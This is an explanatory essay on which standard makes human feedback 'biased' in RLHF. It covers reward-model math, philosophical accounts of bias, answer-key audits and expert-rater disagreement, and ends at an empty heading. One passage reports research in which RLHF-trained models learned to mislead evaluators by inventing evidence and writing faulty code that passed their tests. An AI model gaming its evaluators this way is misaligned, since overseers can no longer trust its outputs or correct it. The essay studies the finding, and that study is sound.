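# What counts as the unbiased reference when human feedback is called biased

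## What it means to call human feedback biased

In artificial intelligence (AI), human feedback means people's judgments of AI models' outputs, such as which of two answers is better, how many points out of five a summary earns, or whether a reply is harmful. Developers use these judgments to train language models and to test finished ones. The people who give them, called annotators or raters, may be contractors working from a long instruction document or ordinary users who click on the reply they like.

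Researchers often describe human feedback as biased, reporting that annotators favor long, flattering or confident answers. But favoring long answers is a bias only relative to some standard for how often long answers should win, and that standard is the reference. There are at least six candidates for it: the opinion of experts or an answer key, the consensus of the crowd, a common measurement scale, the preferences people would have on reflection, the judgment of another AI model, and the full spread of human views. The choice matters because judgments that are biased relative to one reference can be unbiased relative to another.

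### How comparisons train a model

Much human feedback enters training through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people will probably prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first teach a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and train a separate reward model to predict them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers earn high scores from the reward model. RLHF is now one of several training stages, alongside practice on problems whose answers a program can check.

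Human feedback is usually collected as comparisons, because most people can tell a good answer from a bad one more easily than they can write a good one. An annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer still has to make choices, such as which rating scale to use. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, Lambert shows a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale with no tie, which Anthropic used in early work. On the eight-point scale, an annotator who finds two answers equally good must still favour one. Anthropic reduced the eight points to "chosen" and "rejected" before training the reward model.

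In an invented example, annotators compare two answers to each of 100 prompts. One answer is long and confident but contains a factual error, while the other is short, hedged and correct. The annotators choose the long answer in 70 of the 100 pairs. This pattern is plausible, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

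To turn such choices into scores, developers mostly rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each item has a hidden positive strength, and the chance that a judge prefers A to B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Strengths of 7 and 3 give A a 70 percent chance, and so do strengths of 70 and 30. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course on the subject, rewrites each strength as e raised to a score r, because a neural network naturally produces scores that can be negative. The formula becomes

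P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

so that the probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50 percent. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, which means that a score of 4 has no meaning by itself.

The reward model is typically a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. For each pair, training penalises it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the annotator's choice. Suppose the reward model can distinguish the answers in the example only as "long and confident" or "short and hedged". The average penalty is then 0.69 if it scores both kinds equally, and falls to its minimum of 0.61 when it scores the long answers about 0.85 higher, the difference at which the formula gives them exactly a 70 percent probability of being chosen. The factual error affects this calculation only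 if it affected what annotators chose. If they missed it, the reward model cannot learn about it from their choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that, in general, a reward model approximates human preferences and not a ground-truth reward, which nobody observes.

The last step of training can strengthen the annotators' preference. Developers maximise the average score minus a penalty, with weight β, for drifting away from the original model. If the original model was equally likely to give either kind of answer, the optimal model gives the long, wrong answer with odds of 7/3 raised to the power 1/β. That is 70 percent of the time when β is 1, and about 97 percent when β is one quarter. Because training can turn a moderate preference among annotators into nearly uniform behaviour, it matters a good deal whether that preference was a mistake.

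The unbiased reference is hard to identify in RLHF because developers turn to preferences, as Lambert puts it in *Lecture 8*, "when there is no right answer", such as when comparing poems or choosing the kinder of two tones. The chosen answer need not be correct, only preferred to the alternative. Yet Lambert's chapter on preference data lists several biases, and each depends on a standard from outside the comparison. Prefix bias means that an answer's opening influences the choice *disproportionately*, which implies that the opening has some proper share of influence. Sycophancy is excessive agreement or flattery, even at the expense of truthfulness, so truth is part of that standard. The standard for verbosity is harder to name because it would have to include the right length for an answer.

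### Bias and noise

Statistics offers the clearest definition of bias. An estimator is a rule for computing an estimate of some quantity from data. Its bias is its expected value (the average result over all possible data sets) minus the true value of the quantity. Noise is the scatter of individual results around that average, and variance measures this scatter. The mean squared error of an estimator equals its bias squared plus its variance.

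More data reduces noise but not bias. If the 100 choices in the example are independent, the share of 70 percent has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. Ten thousand pairs of the same kind would shrink that to about half a point, but the share would stay near 70 percent, about as far as before from what it should have been. Bias is therefore more troublesome than noise in training data. A company can reduce noise by hiring more annotators, but if they all lean the same way, it will only get a more precise estimate of the wrong share.

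Another difference matters more here: anyone can compute the standard error from the choices alone, but computing the bias also requires the true value. The same data can therefore give different biases. If the long answer should never win, the bias is +70 points. If the two answers are equally good and should split evenly, it is +20. If 70 percent is what the wider population would choose, and the population's choice is the quantity of interest, the bias is zero.

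In statistics, calling an estimate "biased" is not necessarily a criticism. Statisticians often accept a little bias in exchange for a larger reduction in noise. For normally distributed data, for example, dividing the sum of squared deviations by n − 1 gives an unbiased estimate of the variance, while dividing by n + 1 gives a biased estimate with a smaller mean squared error.

People who measure physical things face the same problem of the missing true value, and they have written a way round it into their vocabulary. The International Organization for Standardization, in its ISO 5725 standard of 1994, uses the word *trueness* for how near the average of many repeated measurements comes to "the true or accepted reference value". The word "accepted" does a great deal of work. It lets a laboratory assess its scales without access to the true mass of anything, provided that people agree on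 what to compare the scales with. (The standard prefers "trueness" partly because "bias" has other connotations in fields such as medicine and law.)

In physical measurement, agreement on a reference is backed by standards that national institutes maintain. Laboratories calibrate against reference objects that they can trace, through a chain of comparisons, to the International System of Units. No institute maintains a standard for a good answer to a question about sleep or tax. Researchers still use several accepted references for human feedback, but for each one we have to ask who accepted it and on what grounds.

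The hidden scores in the Bradley–Terry formula could serve as the reference if annotators were all reporting the same real score difference between two answers, with some random error. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the underlying assumption that each answer has a latent reward and that observed choices reflect that reward plus noise of a particular mathematical shape. In the example, the 30 choices of the short answer would then be scatter around a common preference for the long one. But the same work defines the preference probability as the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers one answer to the other, and that chance can be 70 percent for different reasons. Every annotator might waver and pick the long answer seven times in ten, or seven annotators in ten might always want the long answer while the other three never do. In the second case, the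 30 choices reflect a minority's consistent preference rather than noise.

A single anonymous choice per pair looks the same whether annotators disagree because of random error or because their preferences differ. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise comparisons alone cannot identify the mix of preferences among differing annotators, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more answers. Lambert asks "Is disagreement noise or signal?" in the lecture on preferences and leaves the question open.

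Some data has no hidden scores that could serve as the true value. People sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* notes, because different qualities decide different comparisons. A might beat B on accuracy, B beat C on clarity, and C beat A on warmth. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, because if A scores above B and B above C, A must score above C. Training on such data will still produce a reward model, but it would be odd to say that the annotators departed from scores that could not exist. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends reading the formula modestly, as a local approximation to a complex feedback process and not as a claim that human values are literally single numbers.

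### Departure from a norm

The statistical definition of bias needs a quantity to estimate. Many charges of bias concern something looser, such as what an annotator should have paid attention to. The fullest recent account of this looser kind is *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), by the Princeton philosopher Thomas Kelly. An excerpt in Princeton Alumni Weekly traces the word to English lawn bowling, whose players rolled balls with a lead weight in one side. The weight, called the ball's "bias", bent its path away from a known reference, the straight line it would otherwise have taken.

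Kelly replaces the straight line with a norm, defining a bias as "a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness". A review of the book in Public Discourse (2023) illustrates this with a criminal court, whose standard is to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. A court will sometimes fail because of faulty evidence or an honest misjudgment, and these failures are mere errors if they follow no pattern. But if a court fails because the judge believes that defendants of a certain race are probably guilty, the failures are systematic and the judge is biased.

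The norm that defines a bias can change with a person's role. In one of Kelly's cases, a woman named Frieda is certain before the trial that the defendant is guilty. This is bias if she is the judge, but not if she is a witness who saw the crime. Similarly, a preference for thorough, confident answers is a bias in an annotator whose job is to check facts, but arguably not in one who was asked which answer they would rather receive. Whoever writes the annotators' instructions therefore chooses part of the reference. Kelly also holds that our own views on a topic influence whom we call biased about it.

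Kelly distinguishes two senses of "biased". As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains, calling a judge biased in the *pejorative* sense is a criticism: the judge has departed from a genuine norm, one with a claim on how people should act or think. A biased coin also departs from a standard, the equal chances of a fair coin, but calling it biased is not a criticism. Other philosophers take the neutral sense as basic. For Antony (2022), "bias" fundamentally means a bent or tendency, which is not wrong in itself. Johnson's *Varieties of Bias* (2024) develops a functional account, in which biases are assumptions that settle a question when the evidence leaves several answers open. Human vision, for instance, relies on the assumption that light comes from above, so people see shaded circles on a flat page as bumps or hollows. Computer scientists similarly speak of a learning algorithm's inductive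 bias, without which it could not generalise from its training examples to new cases. Someone who says that annotators are biased toward long answers usually means not only that they tend to choose long answers but that they do so too often.

The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives a counterexample to Kelly's account. In basketball, when a defender slides sideways into the path of a player with the ball, the foul is the defender's. A referee who always gets this rule wrong might penalise the attacker instead, equally often for both teams. This referee systematically departs from the rules, and so is biased on Kelly's account. The reviewer objects that, intuitively, the referee is just incompetent. Kelly's book also has an incompetent referee, but that one errs at random and so is not a problem for the account.

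Kelly knows of similar cases, such as people who consistently mispronounce a word or repeat the same mistake in long division. Kelly replies that the account is an *explication*, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's term for replacing a loose everyday concept with a sharper one that is useful for theory. An explication may differ from ordinary usage at the margins. The reviewer objects that someone who takes the same invalid step every time they reason would also count as biased, which is more than a marginal difference. Kelly also cannot easily treat this case as bias in the neutral sense, since people do criticise invalid arguments.

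The reviewer seems right about the English word, but the broad definition suits human feedback better. A reward model trained on the choices of a consistently mistaken annotator goes wrong just as surely as one trained on the choices of an annotator who favors one side, and averaging over more people who share the mistake or the preference doesn't help. So a bias in training data is any systematic departure from the reference, whatever its cause.

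The distinction behind the counterexample still matters for the remedy. Annotators may choose the long answers because they like length and confidence, or because they share the false beliefs in those answers. To find out which, a researcher could move the errors into the short answers and repeat the comparison. Annotators who favor length will still choose the long answers, which are now correct, while those who hold the false beliefs will switch to the short ones. Access to a reliable reference source might be enough to correct the false beliefs. The annotators who favor length would look flawless on the new pairs if the researcher checked only whether they had picked the correct answer, even though they were still choosing by length. Kelly also allows that a biased process can deliver an unbiased outcome.

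*Comments on Kelly* (Berker 2025) also challenges Kelly's distinction between two senses of "bias". It argues that the distinction fails to serve Kelly's purposes, both in answering the counterexamples and in a later argument about scepticism, and that we should doubt whether "bias" has a non-pejorative sense at all. Kelly's reply, *In Defense of Bias* (2025), disputes that every non-evaluative use of the word is a misuse. If Berker is right, reporting a "length bias" in annotators criticises them, even if the researchers meant only to describe a pattern, whereas on Kelly's view the researchers may be using the word as neutrally as we do when we call a coin biased. Either way, they should state what standard they are comparing the annotators with. A coin is biased relative to equal chances, but equal chances are not an obvious default when annotators choose between two answers and one is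 wrong.

### The same 70 choices against six references

If the reference is an answer key, or the opinion of experts who know the facts, the short answer should win every time, so the annotators have made 70 mistakes, all in favor of length and confidence. If the reference is the annotators' own consensus, the long answer is correct wherever most of them picked it, and the biased person is the lone fact-checker who kept choosing the short one. If the reference is a common measurement scale, the biased raters are those who score the same answers more harshly or more leniently than their colleagues do. A preference for length that all the raters share then raises the estimated quality of the long answers instead of counting as bias.

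If the reference is what the annotators would prefer on reflection, and they would change 60 of their 70 choices after learning of the errors, then those 60 were mistakes and the other 10 were not. If the reference is another AI model's judgment, even the direction of the bias depends on the model. The annotators lean toward short answers compared with a model that picks the long one in 90 pairs, and toward long answers compared with a model that picks it in 10. If the reference is the full spread of human judgments, a 70 to 30 split that matches the wider public is unbiased, and a trained model that gives the long answer 97 percent of the time departs from the reference.

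## Expert judgment and answer keys as the reference

The annotators in the example made 70 mistakes in 100 comparisons when judged against an answer key, no matter how many other people would have chosen the same way. The strongest argument for using a key is that when someone can check the answer, the reference does not depend on the raters, so we can discover that all of them are wrong. If a hundred annotators approve a program that crashes on its first input, we can find their mistake by running it.

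The extreme case is a machine-checked proof. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and the rules of logic, regardless of how confident the proof sounds or how many mathematicians like it. AI models now produce proofs in this form, and *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) mentions formally verified work on the Navier–Stokes problem and the generalized Riemann hypothesis.

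Yet a person still has to judge whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. In Lean, for example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero. One can therefore prove that a − b is never negative for natural numbers a and b, even though 3 − 5 is −2 in ordinary arithmetic. Reading the statement takes much less work than checking a proof of thousands of lines, but it requires an expert.

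### What a key shows about annotators

Most human feedback concerns text that no program can check, so researchers who want an answer key have to make one. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, made one to find out what annotators miss. They used 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by AI models. One group of crowdworkers marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error, and another group scored its overall quality from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

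They then generated 1,500 new outputs and varied the tone with instructions that the annotators could not see. One instruction told the model to answer authoritatively and persuasively, another to sound cautious and uncertain, and two more asked for complex or simple language. Crowdworkers supplied most of the 7,200 annotations by marking errors and scoring quality, and a separate group rated how assertive and complex each text was. Because the instructions might have changed the true number of errors, the three authors also checked a subset of 300 outputs themselves. Leaving out refusals, the shares of outputs with a factual error were:

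| Tone of the output | According to crowdworkers | According to the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported fewer errors than the authors in every row, and the gap was widest for assertive text. They also ranked the three tones in the opposite order, so anyone with only their labels would conclude that assertive answers were the most accurate. The authors' figures are rough, since 300 outputs across five settings is about 60 each, and the difference between 20.3 and 24.6 percent is only two or three outputs. But chance cannot plausibly explain the 22-point gap on assertive outputs.

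The reference is weak because it consists of the opinions of three people who already suspected that annotators trust assertive text. They could see the tone of what they were checking, and may have searched confident prose harder because they expected errors there. Hosking and colleagues concede that their labels are "not strictly an unbiased set of ratings", though they consider them a useful estimate of the true error rates. The crowdworkers were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned 60 pence for checking a pair of answers, so part of the gap between the two groups may reflect how much time each spent.

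Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with rated quality, but the authors' labels don't support calling this a bias. Annotators were asked to rate how happy they would be with each answer if they were users, and there is no answer key for that. Hosking and colleagues also point out that the direction of influence is unclear, because good answers may strike people as more assertive.

The paper's own use of "unbiased" shows how easily the reference can shift. It calls quality scores "unbiased" if the annotators had not seen the list of error types, and "biased" if they had checked for errors first. The "biased" scores tracked the errors more closely in almost every case, so they are arguably better if factual accuracy is the standard.

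A preference for convincing answers becomes more serious once a model trains on it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. People judged the models' outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task. Approval rose by 6.0 and 9.4 points in two versions of the reading task, which used different reward models, and by 14.3 points in programming. Correctness barely changed, but the training would have looked successful from the approval figures alone.

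The evaluators also became worse at judging. In one version of the reading task their error rate went from 42.9 to 58.5 percent, although they were choosing between only two answers and a coin would have been wrong half the time. In programming it went from 31.3 to 45.7 percent. The reading model had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence for wrong answers, and the programming model to write faulty code that passed the evaluators' own tests. (The reward in programming was only a stand-in for human approval. The model earned it by passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because evaluators mostly ran simple tests too.)

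The answer key in the reading task also came from people, who worked in groups of three to five with no time limit. The evaluators had three minutes for a passage that would take most of us about 15 minutes to read. So Wen and colleagues were comparing human judgment under time pressure with human judgment under better conditions. This seems a fair standard, because people who have read the whole passage can better judge what is in it. The results are good evidence that the effect can occur but poor evidence of how large it is today, because evaluators with more time would probably make fewer of these errors and the models in both experiments are now several generations old.

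### The arithmetic of an imperfect key

People write keys, and some of the answers will be wrong. Suppose that annotators are wrong on 20 percent of a set of yes/no questions and the key is wrong on 10 percent. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. If the errors are independent, this happens on 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 26 percent of the questions, and a researcher who trusts the key will overstate the annotators' error rate by 6 points. But if the annotators share every error in the key, they disagree with it on only 10 percent of the questions, and the researcher will report half of their true error rate. In general,

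disagreement = c + k − 2s

where c is the crowd's error rate, k is the key's, and s is the share of questions on which both are wrong.

So even if we know how often the key is wrong, we can't work out the crowd's error rate from the disagreement alone. If the crowd and the key disagree on 26 percent of the questions and the key is wrong on 10 percent, the crowd's error rate could be anywhere from 16 percent, if they are never wrong on the same question, to 36 percent, if the crowd gives the same wrong answer whenever the key is wrong.

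Assuming that errors in the key are independent of errors in the answers is convenient but often wrong, because the people who write keys learn from the same texts as the people or models that answer the questions. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) reports a test of five AI models on 59 questions about official texts that contained a serious error when first published. Each question had one answer in the published text and a different one in the later correction. The models often gave neither, but of the 127 answers that matched one of the two texts, 57 matched the uncorrected one. All five models answered that a certain test for plastics in contact with food was not mandatory, which agrees with the European regulation as first published, but the corrected text makes the test mandatory. A grader using a key based on the uncorrected regulation would mark all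 five models right.

When a question has more than two options, two wrong answers can differ, so the formula needs an extra term. In practice, wrong answers match more often than one might expect. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), three AI models answered multiple-choice questions about images. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 64 to 74 percent of the time, compared with 26 or 27 percent after the researchers shuffled the answers across questions.

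When an answer key is used to measure bias, whether its errors lean the same way matters more than how many there are. Suppose the long answer is truly correct in 50 of 100 pairs, but annotators choose it 60 times, a bias of 10 points. If the people who wrote the key made their mistakes at random, they will still have marked the long answer correct about 50 times, and the measured bias will be about right. If long answers impressed them too and they marked 60 correct, the measured bias will be zero. If they distrusted long answers and marked only 45 correct, it will be 15 points. A key with 20 random errors can be a better reference for measuring bias than one with 5 errors that all go against long answers.

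### Audits of answer keys

Recent audits suggest that a 10 percent error rate is not a pessimistic assumption for difficult questions. The most closely examined case is Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark (a standard set of questions for comparing models). The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI describe it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees, wrote its 2,500 questions.

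The organizers accepted a question only if leading models failed it, and this rule tends to select questions with wrong keys. If 50 of 1,000 submissions have a wrong key and models correctly answer 80 percent of the 950 sound ones, the rule removes 760 sound questions and leaves 190. But a model that correctly answers one of the other 50 is marked as having failed, so almost all of those survive. Wrong keys then make up about 50 of the 240 remaining questions, or 21 percent, up from 5 percent of the submissions.

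Expert reviewers could have caught such questions, but the organizers did not expect them to verify every solution in full. The organizers instead recruited students from top American universities to work through samples of 200 questions, and discussed each apparent error with the question's author. They estimated an "expert disagreement rate" of 15.4 percent.

In 2025, FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI for scientific research, used human reviewers and AI to check the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam against the published literature. It found about 29 percent of them incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Scale AI responded with its own review of biology, chemistry and health questions. An update to *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, an online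 copy of the FutureHouse audit, gives the result as about 18 percent.

Part of the difference comes from the counting rule. If a single dissenting expert can flag a question, Scale AI's 18 percent rises to 25 percent. The organizers defend requiring more than one dissenter by noting that one reviewer sometimes knew of a decades-old paper confirming an answer the others doubted. That defense is reasonable, but it means the key's error rate depends partly on how many experts it takes to overrule the question's author.

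In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba checked all 2,500 questions in the benchmark. They had outside experts judge each question and answer, ran several AI models on the question eight times, and left the final decision to their own experts. They passed 668 questions as released, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Not all the revised questions had wrong answers, since the team also repaired bad wording and faulty explanations. One reason for marking a question uncertain was that experts could not resolve their disagreement about it.

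The eight models the team tested scored 7 to 10 points higher on the new version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original problem or answer was wrong. Much of that rise probably reflects better answer keys. But models helped decide which questions needed repair, so some of the rise may come from revised keys that lean toward models' answers.

Answer keys can be wrong even in mathematics, where a correct key should be easiest to write. FrontierMath is a benchmark of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted, and that typically take a researcher hours to solve. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A corrected version followed a month later, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) puts the share of problems with errors at 42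 percent. Some of these errors may be badly posed questions rather than wrong answers, but a problem can have a definite answer that nobody has yet written down correctly.

Answer keys for easier benchmarks have fewer errors. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder ran twelve models on 5,406 questions from MMLU, an older multiple-choice test. Of the 69 disputed questions, 63 had incorrect answer keys (EconoTimes, *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions*, 2026). That is 1.2 percent of all the questions tested, and the true share may be higher, because a question isn't disputed when the models make the same error as the key.

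How much a wrong answer key matters depends on what the key is used for. *From Small to Large* (2026) had an AI model audit the keys of 612 medical questions, and a second reviewer, instructed to defend the published answers, let 125 of the model's objections stand. Of those 125 questions, 65 were among the 107 that all twelve tested models had missed, and none were among the 60 that all twelve had solved. Removing the 125 questions raised every model's score by two or three points and left the ranking almost unchanged. Errors that lower every model's score by about the same amount can leave a ranking intact, but they directly change an estimated error rate, such as the claim that annotators are wrong 26 percent of the time. Wrong keys affect training even more, because a model trained on them is rewarded for wrong answers.

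### When experts judge helpfulness or harm

Auditors try to find the answer that experts would accept after seeing all the evidence. But annotators often have to judge whether a reply is helpful or harmful, and experts can disagree about that even when they see the same reply.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going through the scoring guide and practising together, then scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including correctness, empathy and potential harm. They did not know which model had written each response.

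The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from differences between the responses rather than differences between raters or random error. For a single rater, the correlation ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, depending on the factor. Under a common guideline, anything below 0.40 is poor. Averaging the ratings of all three psychiatrists raised the overall figure from 0.269 to 0.525, which is fair under the same guideline.

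The lowest figure was for boundaries, meaning how clearly a response states the limits of what an AI can do. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a score of 2, and explained in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, not a professional. Another was satisfied if the response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Their average scores for boundaries differed by 1.69 points. Whichever psychiatrist is the reference, the other has a bias of that size, positive for the more lenient one and negative for the stricter one. Where one gave a 4 and the other a 2, averaging the scores gives a 3, which matches neither standard.

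According to the study's abstract, disagreement was greatest about suicide and self-harm. In the detailed results, however, it was slightly greater for responses that might reinforce hallucinations (an average deviation of 0.602 points) than for those that might support suicidal thoughts (0.598). Disagreement was lowest for responses about ADHD (0.461). These differences are modest, but they don't suggest that experts agree more when the stakes are higher.

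Psychiatry may be an unusually hard case, but *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026) reports similar intraclass correlations for six senior diabetes clinicians, from 0.087 for clinical accuracy to 0.324 for empathy and for how easily a patient could act on the advice. The figure for accuracy may be lowest because the answers were about equally accurate. The intraclass correlation is low whenever there is little real difference for raters to detect, so a low figure does not always mean that experts hold different standards.

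Experts can also agree well. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), the average of five experts' ratings had a reliability of 0.940 for Western diagnoses and 0.748 for instructions on how to take the treatment. An average is always more reliable than one person's rating, so these figures can't be compared directly with the others. The standard formula converts them to about 0.76 and 0.37 for a single expert. Even 0.37 is higher than any agreement figure for the psychiatrists or the diabetes clinicians.

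Agreement between assessors seems to depend more on the type of question than on their profession. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) compares rankings of doctors and AI systems in simulated consultations. Assessments agreed moderately to strongly when they followed a checklist written for the case, with items such as whether the doctor or AI had noticed warning signs. They agreed poorly on whether the doctor or AI had explained things clearly or addressed the patient's concerns. A detailed checklist can therefore make a reference more consistent, but its writer decides what a good consultation contains.

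Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists' disagreement is normative, meaning that it concerns what an AI ought to do, and that better measurement would not remove it. This seems right about boundaries but less convincing for some other factors. One psychiatrist worried that a safe but cold reply would make people close the chat and not try again. A study that followed users could test that prediction. Where experts disagree about consequences, there may be a right answer that nobody knows yet, and the case for an expert reference is stronger than the agreement figures suggest.

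Someone also has to decide who counts as an expert. Hosking and colleagues chose themselves, the organizers of Humanity's Last Exam relied on students for their main audits, and Jafari and colleagues deliberately chose psychiatrists with different specialties and outlooks. Researchers can test candidates on factual questions with known answers and keep those who do well, but there is seldom such a test for judging harm, so they rely on credentials instead. Credentials are not always a good substitute. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians predicted suicide risk only marginally better than chance.

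Experts can also agree because of how they were chosen, and that agreement then seems to justify relying on them. The most lenient of the three psychiatrists gave an average score of 4.19, and the whole panel averaged 3.86. Three psychiatrists who shared that lenient outlook would probably have agreed much more and rated the same responses about a third of a point higher. High agreement among experts is therefore weak evidence that they are a good reference, unless the researchers also explain how they chose the panel.

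## The crowd's own consensus as the reference

Most annotation projects have no answer key, and often no expert who could write one. But when several people label the same items, their answers are evidence of who is reliable. Suppose ten annotators separately label 1,000 comments as toxic or harmless. Nine agree with one another on about 90 percent of the comments, while the tenth agrees with each of the others on about half. Even without a key, we can suspect that the tenth is unreliable, because people who judge correctly all give the one correct answer, while people who guess have no reason to make the same mistakes.

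When the consensus is the reference, everyone's judgments are also checked. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, report that about a third of medical articles evaluating a diagnostic test used no well-defined gold standard. If researchers in that position treated the senior clinician as infallible, they would count the clinician's mistakes as errors by every colleague who got the case right.

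The simplest consensus is a majority vote. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) uses the majority label of eleven language models to approximate the truth. However, a majority vote gives careful and careless raters equal weight, and it doesn't measure how often the majority is wrong. Truth inference addresses both problems by estimating the correct labels and each rater's error rates together.

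### Estimating error rates without a key

The standard method comes from *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979). In the paper's example, five anaesthetists read a standard form for each of 45 patients and rated the patient's fitness for surgery on a four-point scale. One of them rated every patient three times, several weeks apart. Each patient therefore had seven ratings, but nobody knew the patient's true fitness level.

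The model assumes that each patient i has one unobserved (latent) true class, and that a share π(k) of patients belongs to class k. Each rater j has a confusion matrix, a table in which θ_j(k, l) is the probability that the rater answers l when the true class is k. The matrix records which mistakes a rater makes as well as how often, so an anaesthetist who often rates healthy patients one class too low has a different matrix from one who errs in all directions. The model also assumes conditional independence, meaning that among patients with the same true class, one rater's errors don't help predict another's.

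The expectation–maximization (EM) algorithm estimates the true classes and the confusion matrices together. It starts with a guess at the classes, usually based on the majority answer, and calculates the confusion matrices by counting as if that guess were correct. It then uses the matrices to work out the probable true classes, and keeps alternating between the two calculations. T(i, k) is the current probability that patient i belongs to class k.

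In the M-step, the algorithm treats these probabilities as fractional patients and counts:

π(k) = average of T(i, k) over all patients

θ_j(k, l) = sum of T(i, k) over patients whom rater j put in class l, divided by the sum of T(i, k) over all patients

In the E-step, it uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities. If y(i, j) is rater j's answer for patient i, then

T(i, k) = π(k) × product over j of θ_j(k, y(i, j)), divided by the same expression summed over all classes

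The algorithm repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing. Dawid and Skene call it a "slow but sure" way of finding the parameters that make the observed ratings most probable, although it can stop at a solution that is the best only among nearby ones.

Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models of Repeated Categorical Ratings*, fitted a Bayesian version of the model to the same data. They estimated that the anaesthetist with three sets of ratings recognised a class 1 patient 86 percent of the time and put such a patient in class 2 10 percent of the time. For most patients, the model assigned nearly all the probability to one class. For the third patient on the list, it assigned a probability of 61 percent to class 2 and 39 percent to class 1.

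That certainty depends on conditional independence, which is questionable even here. All five anaesthetists read the same form, so if it left out a heart condition, they could all be wrong about the patient. The errors in one person's three ratings of the same form are also unlikely to be independent. The "true class" is at best the class that anaesthetists would infer from the form.

An example from Walter and Irwig shows how the method differs from a majority vote. Three radiologists examined the chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the lining of the lungs. The table shows how often each radiologist disagreed with the other two, and the share of true cases each missed when judged against two different references.

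| Radiologist | Disagreed with both others | Missed cases (majority vote) | Missed cases (latent class model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 men | 14.5% | 23.5% |
| 2 | 78 men | 25.0% | 35.6% |
| 3 | 33 men | 15.8% | 25.1% |

All three radiologists look better when judged against the majority vote, partly because each one's own vote helps to form it. When two of them miss a case, the majority vote classifies the man as healthy, so their misses aren't counted. The latent class model allows for such cases and estimates that 5.4 percent of the men had the condition, compared with 4.5 percent by majority vote. The estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points for the shares of missed cases.

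Radiologist 2 looks the least accurate by either method. But Walter and Irwig point out that this radiologist may have used different criteria, and that the results are also consistent with correlated errors between radiologists 1 and 3. If those two tend to make the same mistakes, each will seem to confirm the other, and radiologist 2 will look inaccurate for disagreeing with them. The data can't show whether this happened. With three raters and two classes, the model has seven unknowns and the table of answers has seven independent counts, which leaves none to test the assumption that the radiologists' errors are independent.

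GLAD, a later model that Whitehill and colleagues introduced in 2009, also accounts for the difficulty of each item. It sets the probability that a rater labels an item correctly to 1 / (1 + exp(−αβ)), where α is the rater's skill and β, which is always positive, is higher for easier items. A skilled rater's mistake on an easy item is therefore stronger evidence of carelessness than a mistake on a hard one. But as items get harder, the accuracy of a rater with positive skill falls toward 50 percent but never below it, so GLAD cannot represent a trick question that most competent raters get wrong.

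### Why the raters have to beat chance

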